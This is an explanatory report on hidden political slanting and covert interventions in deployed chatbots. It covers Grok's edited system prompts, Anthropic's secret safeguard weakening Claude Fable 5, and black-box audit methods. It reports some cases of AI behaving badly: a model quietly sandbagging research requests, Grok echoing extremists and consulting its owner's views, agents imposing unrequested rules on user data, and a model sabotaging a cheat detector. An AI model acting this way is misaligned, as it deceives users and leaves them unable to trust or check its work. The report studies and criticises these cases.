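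Participants also heard from only one persuader about each issue. In ordinary life they would also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, some of which would argue the opposite. These competing messages help to explain why political advertising has such small effects. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the election.

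Competition between campaigns offers less protection against a hidden slant than against advertisements, because opponents can't reply to a slant they haven't noticed. Users are also less likely to be on their guard, because they came to the chatbot for information, not an argument.

The number of users also matters, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If a million of them each had one conversation with a model given a hidden instruction, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' trial, an effect of 10.6 points would mean that about 106,000 gave a different answer immediately afterwards. If 14% of the effect remained after ten months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, about 15,000 would still do so, and 15,000 votes can decide a close election. The 15,000 figure is rough because it combines two trials that measured opinion differently and assumes that people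 pay as much attention as they did in the experiment.

People also return to the same chatbot, so a company can renew an effect before it fades completely. In an invented example, suppose one conversation a month moves a person by 3 points, and 40% of the total shift survives until the next one. After many months, the shift levels off at 3/(1 − 0.4), or 5 points, just after each conversation and 2 points just before the next.

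The example assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, but Aldahoul and colleagues describe such compounding as an open question. The limited evidence suggests caution, because the eight-week trial of covert persuasion mentioned earlier found little effect on political views.

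## Grok in 2025, a public chatbot whose political answers were changed by its owner

Grok, unlike the chatbots researchers slanted for those trials, is a commercial product, and its owner changed its political answers while the public was using it. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes X users asking Grok to referee their arguments. Between February and July 2025, Grok's system prompt changed several times in ways that affected its political answers.

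### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read the prompt.

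In May, Grok began repeating claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a staff member had added a warning on the subject to the prompt, again without approval, and xAI quickly disabled it. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that anyone could compare versions.

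Both explanations may be true. If they are, a single employee was able to change what Grok told all its users, and this happened twice in about three months.

### The changes of July 2025

The July changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok had answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

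Around July 6, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, quotes the next sentence in the prompt: "No need to repeat this to the user." Anyone could read the instructions on GitHub, but most users would never look there.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a Grok reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, attributed the shift to the new prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was unclear whether Musk was directing the changes.

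On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. Four days later, the company said it had experimented with the prompt and found three lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to reinforce any leanings the user had already shown, including hate speech.

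If xAI's account is right, two of the three lines were non-political instructions to be engaging and agreeable, as many companies want their chatbots to be. By that account, these instructions led Grok to agree with extremists when it replied in a thread full of them.

Willison pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompts xAI had published, so the public record was missing a key part. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt could fully explain the behaviour, since small changes of wording do not push other companies' models into racism. Willison added that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, such a small change could have had that effect only if xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors.

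Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Willison doubted that Grok had been instructed to consult Musk, because it would readily repeat its system prompt and the text contained no such instruction. Reading the prompt would therefore not have revealed this leaning. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said.

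xAI's next changes pointed in different directions. On July 11, it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The same day, it announced a fix for the searches, telling Grok 4 that its responses must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

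### The New York Times test

In September 2025, *The New York Times* published a test of how these changes had affected Grok's answers. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. They repeated the questions with a series of xAI's past system prompts. New England Public Media (2025) describes the study as covering thousands of answers.

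One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under its May 16 prompt, but under its July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData quotes. The newspaper took this as a sign that Musk's ability to alter Grok was limited. One possible reason is that an instruction to distrust the media doesn't specify a conclusion, so the model gives the answers its training favours on each subject.

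An average can hide changes that go in opposite directions. More than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) moved to the right, and a third (about 14) moved to the left. If each had moved by one step on some scale, the net shift would be 7 steps to the right, or 0.17 of a step per question. An auditor who looked only at that average would conclude that little had happened, although about 35 of the 41 answers had changed.

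The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without the public prompt. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports this fairly well, although ChatGPT and Gemini have their own leanings, so they aren't a neutral standard.

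### Why the reporters could run this test

The *Times* reporters had no access to Grok's weights or activations. But xAI had published its old prompts, and the API accepted whatever text the reporters sent, so months later they could recreate the Grok of May or early July and ask it new questions.

Outsiders could not have tested a steering vector in the same way. They would have needed the vector, the layer where xAI added it and the steering strength. They would also have needed the model's weights, because an ordinary API gives users no way to add a vector. xAI released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, and researchers could experiment on that one freely, but a different model was answering the public in July 2025.

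Fine-tuning poses a similar difficulty. Once a company replaces a model's weights and withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer question it. They can only compare new answers with old ones that someone happened to save. The reporters did not need saved answers, because they could reproduce the old behaviour from the old text.

Replaying prompts still has limits. The lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies were not in the published record, so a replay of that record would have missed them. The public Grok also received the surrounding thread on X, which xAI said had shaped its replies, while survey questions come without a thread. And if Bicking was right that earlier training had made Grok unusually easy to sway, swapping prompts would show how much its answers changed but not why they changed so easily.

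### A crude method that was enough

Sceptics of steering argue that a company can slant its chatbot by other means, and Grok supports their argument. xAI changed most of Grok's answers to a political survey within weeks using a few sentences of plain English, without steering vectors or retraining.

But the method's crudeness also made it easier to detect. Users could read the February instruction. The July prompt produced replies so extreme that xAI had to explain itself in public, and the prompt's published wording let a newspaper measure the quieter changes two months later. A company that wanted to avoid such exposure would have reason to prefer steering or fine-tuning, even if they slanted the answers no more than a prompt did.

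The exposure of the changes to Grok is also weak evidence that companies generally get caught, because slants that nobody discovers go unreported. The known cases will therefore tend to be the clumsy ones.

No published study shows how the changes affected the opinions of Grok's users, and the trials in the previous section don't supply an estimate. Aldahoul and colleagues tested a hidden instruction to argue for a side and a mere leaning. The July prompt falls somewhere between the two, since it told Grok which sources to doubt but not which side to take. Patrick Murphy, an AI executive and former Biden appointee, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a tool like Grok could sway public opinion. His claim is plausible, but it was not based on any measurement.

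### Grok and its rivals since then

Later comparisons disagree about where Grok stands. In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers, participants rated Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. The *Times* measured how far Grok's answers moved, not where they ended up relative to other chatbots, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

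In June 2026, *The Washington Post* found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than its main rivals but still made left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

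The most striking result came two weeks before the American midterm elections. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race. The models could search the web, and the researchers told them to give one name without hedging. This table is calculated from the counts in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

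| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| The Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When naming a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Across all answers, including refusals, the figures are 75% and 66%.

The researchers then turned web search off for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in its weights, while Grok's depended mainly on what it searched for and which sources it found. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that 39% of Grok's answers pointed to a conservative Christian voter guide and 23% to the website of Turning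 Point Action, a conservative campaign group.

If Parikh is right, a deployer could also slant a chatbot through search, by favouring certain sources without changing the prompt, the activations or the weights. The Convovo results don't show that xAI did this. The effect of search is also hard to separate from the effect of Grok's training or instructions, which must explain why Grok used search terms about immigration, taxes and crime more often than GPT did. Three answers without search are too few to show how Grok would usually answer without it.

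The test is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the consumer apps for both chatbots refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the results do not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' refusals and produced similar recommendations.

Grok did better in a test by Vetto, which measured how well models stayed neutral over simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages about the Brazilian election, with no system prompt. Grok 4.3 came first with 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 57% and GPT-5.5 with 34%. A model can evidently stay neutral when a user presses it for agreement and still choose one party almost every time when told to search and name a candidate. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 66% of Grok 4.3's answers about how to vote in the United States were accurate and complete, compared with 89% of GPT-5.5's.

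It is doubtful that anyone could now repeat the *Times* test as cleanly. xAI's collection of prompts was still public in late May 2026, when the software index SourcePulse listed it under *grok-prompts*, but the listing doesn't show that the prompts are current or complete. In July 2025, xAI was updating the collection by hand, and in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison urged the company to automate the updates. That post also describes the most expensive version of Grok apparently refusing to show its prompt, though Willison later added that a display fault might be the cause.

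The Convovo researchers also found that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, roughly 900 words, that they could not read or remove, even though they had written no system prompt. This text might contain political instructions or just describe the search tools. Either way, a reporter who replayed an old prompt through that connection would be adding it to text that only xAI can see.

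## Claude Fable 5 and the steering its users could not see

Reporters could replay Grok's old instructions because xAI had published them as text. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden intervention that outsiders could not have replayed this way. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful to people building rival AI systems and had no political aim. It listed steering vectors among its methods.

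### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions, to a small number of approved partners. Anthropic published a 319-page system card with the two models, reporting their tests and safeguards. It has since rewritten one passage of the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original, which covered requests for help developing the most advanced, or "frontier", language models. The examples were software for a model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

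Users could see when Fable 5's other new safeguards took effect. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, checked requests for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. When a request was about frontier model development, Fable 5 still answered it and the user saw no notice. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness for these requests through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually means training a small set of weights instead of the whole model.

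Fable 5 answered the affected requests itself, in a deliberately weakened form. Some of the press got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes Fable 5 quietly passing requests to a lesser model, which Anthropic's original text had ruled out.

The words "such as" and "or" leave it unclear which method Anthropic used on which requests. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the withdrawn safeguard a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That description fits steering, or extra weights loaded as the model runs, better than it fits a reworded prompt, but it doesn't establish which method Anthropic used. So there is good evidence that Anthropic altered the running model in some way, but weaker evidence that it used steering vectors.

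According to the revised card, early prototypes also made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and Anthropic saw signs of apparent distress. The company, which treats the possible welfare of its models as a concern, then tracked such signs with probes and other measures, and reports that the version it launched did not increase them. Weakening a model on one subject without visibly breaking it evidently took some work.

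Anthropic said its purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development in general, and in particular to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban alone does little to stop developers who ignore it.

### Who it affected and how they found out

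Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the share could have been much larger. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and all the affected requests came from them, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude more than most customers do, which would lower the share. If they used it ten times as much as the average customer, the share would be 3%.

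Users learned of the intervention by reading about it, not by noticing worse answers. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised to discuss each new safeguard in turn, but it covered only those for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The hidden safeguard appeared in the system card, where a reader named Jonathon Ready drew attention to it. The backlash began within hours of the release, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

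Anthropic had therefore disclosed the safeguard, but in a form unlikely to reach the people it affected. An engineer who asked Fable 5 for help with training code on June 9 would have seen no sign of it in the conversation or the launch post. Even someone who had read the disclosure could not have told whether the safeguard applied to a given answer.

Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. Goldman's June 10 article includes the company's apology, and the revised system card is dated June 11.

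### What is known about steering in deployed products

That spring, a commenter on an AI forum wrote that they did not think OpenAI or Anthropic used steering vectors in deployment, but were less sure about Google DeepMind. The commenter may well have been right at the time, but by June Anthropic had named steering vectors as a safeguard in a product open to everyone.

Before the June safeguard, the public evidence of steering at Anthropic came mainly from research and testing. The Fable 5 card also includes examples of this. In one, researchers steered against Mythos 5's awareness that it was being graded, to see how its behaviour changed. The company uses such experiments to learn about its model, whereas the June safeguard changed what customers received.

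No other large AI company appears to have disclosed using steering vectors in a deployed chatbot since then. This is only weak evidence that none uses them, since outsiders know of Anthropic's case only because the company disclosed it, and the reaction gave its competitors little encouragement to do the same.

Anthropic's safeguard acted only on certain subjects and left the model's other replies alone, whereas Kirk and colleagues steered every reply a participant received. This selectivity is relevant to covert persuasion because a deployer could use it to slant answers about an election. People who asked about cooking or tax returns would still get the ordinary model, with none of the side effects that might reveal the steering. The safeguard was not an attempt to change anyone's opinions or make users dependent, and nothing suggests that it had either effect.

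It is unclear how well this would work. Anthropic's estimate covers how often the safeguard would act, not how much it would weaken an answer. Making a model worse at writing training code is also easier than making it quietly persuasive.

### The case for a hidden safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

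A developer whose request for training code triggers a notice can reword the request, or split it into innocent-looking parts, until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier has to catch requests that look only slightly suspicious, so it will also catch many harmless ones. Without a notice, the developer can't tell whether a change worked, so the classifier can stay narrow and affect fewer innocent users.

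Later events give this argument some support. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one user reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the math in a published machine-learning paper, which is hardly an attempt to build a rival model. The user added that the work was of high quality and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

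The argument is weaker when applied to the developers who worried Anthropic most. A serious competitor has good reason to read a rival's system card, and could then have compared Fable 5's results with another model's on the same task. This would have been slower than watching for a notice, but a company that trains its own models could easily have done it. A student or a small laboratory would have been less likely to know there was anything to check.

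### The objections

Goldman reports that many critics think a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that a researcher could never know whether the safeguard had affected a particular request. Fable 5 might appear to be trying its best while "sandbagging", or performing below its ability.

This doubt also affects people whose answers the safeguard never weakened. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and that every weakened answer is poor. If the safeguard weakens 0.03% of answers, it accounts for about 0.6% of the poor ones. In an organisation where it weakens 30% of answers, it accounts for about 90% of the poor ones. A user who doesn't know which rate applies to them can't tell whether to blame a bad answer on their own question, the model's limits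 or Anthropic.

Huxiu's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), a hostile commentary on a later dispute, argues that when an experiment fails despite sound code, a research team at least learns that its approach is a dead end. If the code is secretly flawed, the team may abandon an approach that would have worked.

Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Willison thought the justification sounded rather like science fiction, and disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that conflicts with its maker's goals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the policy would hold back people who use AI to study diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Anthropic had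 said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but researchers could not check whether it affected their own.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while making it worse for everyone else. The frontier would keep advancing, he said, and one company would hold more of the power. His objection applies to the safeguard's purpose as well as its secrecy. If the danger lies in faster AI development, restricting only competitors is at best a partial remedy. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own precautions more than those of others, but outsiders cannot verify that this trust is justified.

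Anthropic's risk assessment in the card considers the danger that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. From the outside, a model that secretly does poor work on its maker's orders would look much the same as one that does so for its own reasons. Hidden safeguards therefore also make it harder for users to report real misbehaviour, because they can't tell it from company policy.

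*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, says Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were commercial. But it calls the restriction's original, secret form a serious mistake.

### What replaced it

Anthropic apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It told users they should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

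Under the revised card, a flagged request in the Claude apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. A flagged API request is blocked, and the developer receives a reason. Developers can also choose to have another model answer automatically, in which case the response records the change.

This addressed the complaint that users could not tell when Anthropic had intervened. It did not resolve Howard's objection, because Anthropic could still use Fable 5 for this work and outsiders could not. Willison welcomed the notice but wrote that it would be much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

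### Limits trained into Fable 5.2

The argument returned in November, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. On November 24 Pietro Schirano, a software executive who used to work at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage". *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the post drew 2.5 million views. Huxiu describes several similar complaints. One researcher said Claude had cut a setting called the learning rate to a hundredth of its value without asking, so the model under training barely learned. Another developer said his image generator was worse after 24,000 training steps with Claude's code than after 4,000 steps with a rival model's code.

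In a reply on X, Anthropic employee Edwin Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work, but confirmed that the company had used invisible safeguards on some language-model research for two days in June. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the reply was not an official company statement, though Arbus wrote as "we". Faisal describes a recirculating excerpt about those safeguards as unverified, but Anthropic's revised system card confirms that the safeguards existed and that the company replaced them.

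Arbus also said, according to Huxiu, that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities during training, including its ability to improve the design of language models and to speed up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The aim was to keep Fable 5.2 near the level of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. According to Faisal, Anthropic says that it had disclosed these limits and that they cover a narrow set of skills.

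The limits do not explain all the complaints. The head of a matchmaking service said that Claude had deleted some members' preferences about skin colour. According to Huxiu's account of the logs, one of Claude's agents labelled ethnicity a protected characteristic and another extended the rule to skin colour. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) notes that Anthropic blamed excessive caution for some of the reports. This case looks more like that than like an attempt to hold back AI research.

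Ordinary failures could explain other cases. Kowalski (2026) points out in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that Mythos 5.2 gave up on 63% of research tasks in Anthropic's own tests without running an experiment. Huxiu suspects bad habits from training, and cites earlier Anthropic research in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sabotaged a tool for detecting cheats about 12% of the time. The developers' evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. It comes mostly from single projects, and in at least two of the cases a rival company's model had audited Claude's code.

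Anthropic's denial would probably have been easier to believe if the company had never hidden a safeguard, but developers who got bad code in November knew that it had secretly weakened answers in June.

The remedy Anthropic adopted in June also works poorly for limits like those in Fable 5.2. When a classifier flags a request, the software can show a notice. A limit in the weights is always present, so there is no obvious moment for a warning. Users can learn of the limit only if Anthropic tells them in advance or someone tests the model against what it should be able to do.

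## Testing a chatbot for a hidden slant from the outside

Most researchers and journalists can only run an outside audit, which tests a chatbot through its answers alone. They can check whether the chatbot runs on the model its provider names, or whether its answers are slanted, but the result of one check doesn't determine the result of the other. A line in the system prompt can slant the answers even if the chatbot runs on the advertised model. A provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model may not add any political slant.

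### Checking which model is answering

Researchers developed identity tests mainly to catch dishonest resellers. Many companies sell access to models that others built, and a reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. The tests compare the service's answers with those from a version of the model that the tester trusts, called the reference. A hidden slant also makes answers differ from the reference, so the same tests might detect it.

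Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send 100 ordinary prompts once each to the service and 100 times each to their own copy of the model. They score every reply by how highly the copy ranks the reply's words as likely next words. If the service runs the same model, its score for each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's 100 scores, so over 100 prompts its positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test reports a difference when the positions are so uneven that chance would produce such a pattern less than 5% of the time.

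Zhu and colleagues tried this on models with a hidden "jailbreak" prompt, which tells a model to ignore its safety rules. They varied the share of replies that came from the altered model from none to all, and the test's average detection rate over that range was 86% to 90%. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples. It mostly missed models whose weights the researchers had compressed to 8 bits, but this compression changes the answers very little. When the same model ran on a different graphics processor, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials.

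*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses obscure facts instead of ordinary prompts. The researchers look for questions that one model always answers the same way but other models often answer differently, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answer can be wrong, because a model's consistent mistakes identify it just as well. They put these questions to the company's official service and then to the reseller's.

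The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 such questions. The official service contradicted its earlier answers on 1.3% of them, or about 3. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, or about 10 questions. One reseller's version gave a different answer on 13.4% of the questions, or about 30, so the test flagged it. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models.

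The newest of the three tests comes from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. It measures how surprising each reply is to the tester's own copy of the advertised model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at word t (minus the logarithm of the probability the copy gave it), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise at that point under the copy's probabilities. The sums run over every word in the reply. A reply from the advertised model should have a z near 0, and one from another model will often have a higher z.

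Honest providers also choose different settings, which can make all their replies slightly more or less surprising. Mei and colleagues first adjust the copy's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, until the z values are centered around zero. They then count the replies with a z above 3 and flag the service if the count is higher than honest settings would explain. In their tests, this limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200.

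| Test | Reference it needs | What it caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The model's weights | Hidden jailbreak prompts, 86% to 90% on average | 6% to 9% |
| Fang and colleagues | The company's official service | 155 of 155 full swaps | 0 of 16 |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | A swap of 10% of replies, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services |

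### Whether a slanted prompt would pass

Zhu and colleagues' test counts any change in the answers as a difference, even one caused by a prompt. The two newer tests are designed to allow changes of prompt, because honest companies routinely add their own instructions. Fang and colleagues' test caught all 60 swaps and raised no false alarms in 30 checks when run on models with instructions for customer support, medical triage and other roles. A prompt that told the model to favour one party would almost certainly pass, since it would not change the model's recall of boiling points.

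The result is less clear for Mei and colleagues' test. They included a default system prompt among the honest settings, yet the test still flagged one provider that openly adds its own prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. The test might therefore flag a slanted prompt too, but a tester could not learn from the flag whether the prompt concerned politics or formatting. A provider could truthfully reply that it had only customised the model.

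The choice of test questions also matters. Mei and colleagues used ordinary conversations, programming and mathematics. An instruction about elections would leave nearly all of these answers unchanged, so even a test that counted every prompt as a difference could miss it. An auditor looking for a political slant would do better using Zhu and colleagues' test with political questions. This might also reveal steering, because the test uses only the text, but none of the three papers reports trying it on a steered model.

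This approach works only when the tester has the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. For those models, the best available reference is the company's own service. If the company has slanted that service, the reference has the same slant and the comparison shows no difference. The *New York Times* reporters could learn something by comparing the public Grok with its business version because xAI ran the two with different instructions.

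Fang and colleagues' method can still show that a closed model has changed since an earlier test. All 16 of their models gave consistent answers for seven weeks. About six months after the first test, they retested 11 services and found that one model, GLM-5, gave answers that contradicted its earlier ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A tester would know from this that something had changed, but not whether the change affected political answers.

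### Measuring a lean

Researchers usually measure a lean directly by giving the model a political questionnaire. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the system prompt changes the result. It gave seven commercial models 70 political statements under 13 conditions, ten times each, and collected 63,700 answers. The system prompt had no political content in one condition and described a persona in the other 12, such as a moderate economic leftist or a hardline social authoritarian.

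The choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The researchers acknowledge that these shares partly reflect their design, because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. They also cite a study that kept the persona fixed and changed the questionnaire, in which the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. Still, a model's score without a system prompt is evidently a poor guide to how it will answer inside a product whose prompt outsiders haven't seen.

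Nearly all the models in the experiment started on the economic left, so they had further to move right. The strongest right-wing economic prompt moved them by 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one by 38, but the left-wing prompt brought them closer to its extreme than the right-wing prompt did to its own. An auditor who compared only the sizes of the shifts could mistakenly conclude that the models were easier to steer right.

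The models had to choose all of these answers from a scale running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the personas were blunter than a cautious deployer would write. With no persona, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. With the most extreme left-wing prompt, the average share across models fell from 38% to 2%. A sudden drop in neutral answers could therefore be a useful warning sign, even before a tester knows which way the new answers lean.

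### Why the centre of the scale is not neutral

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages, varying the wording of the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. All of these can change a model's score, so a difference between two audits may come from the questionnaire rather than the chatbot.

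They also worked out how the test calculates its scores. A model that picks answers at random lands, on average, in the exact centre, so it looks moderate. A model that agrees with every statement can land near an edge without having consistent politics. The centre does not represent average public opinion, since public opinion differs between countries and the test has hardly changed since 2001.

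Auditors can avoid defining neutrality by comparing a chatbot with itself, at two dates or for two kinds of user. They can then detect that its answers to the same question have moved to the right without knowing where the true centre lies. But the comparison cannot reveal a slant that was present from the start and applies to everyone. To find that, they need an outside standard of neutrality, such as approval from both sides.

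Another method is to ask mirrored questions, such as asking for the best case for each party's tax policy, and compare how well the chatbot answers them. According to Bućan and colleagues, Anthropic checks its models with such paired prompts, while OpenAI measures things such as political refusals and uneven coverage. These checks can catch a chatbot that argues well for one side and grudgingly for the other. They would be less useful for a question with no natural mirror image, such as how tariffs have affected the country.

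### The Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT users

Most political audits send questions through an API, which leaves out the instructions and search tools that the app adds, and any memory it keeps of the user. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to keep. Two users can therefore get different answers to the same question, and both answers can differ from the one a tester gets.

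The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton University researchers. Between October 31 and November 3, just before the American midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account and recorded the answers. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

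The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If, to use invented numbers, answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.6 points on average, while two answers with the same setting differed by 0.5, only the extra 0.1 would be an effect of memory.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Turning memory on changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than chance variation did, or roughly 0.1 points on this scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers had asked participants about their politics but never told ChatGPT what they said, so it must have had some hint from another source, most likely the participants' earlier conversations.

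The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026) quotes a passage in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* which says that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

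The very small average effect could mean that nearly every answer moved slightly, or that about one in twelve moved by a full point and the rest did not change. In one example, the chatbot's answer to a Michigan Democrat scored 0 without memory and −3 with memory, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Single examples are weak evidence, because answers also vary by chance and the researchers chose which ones to show. They describe the whole analysis as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

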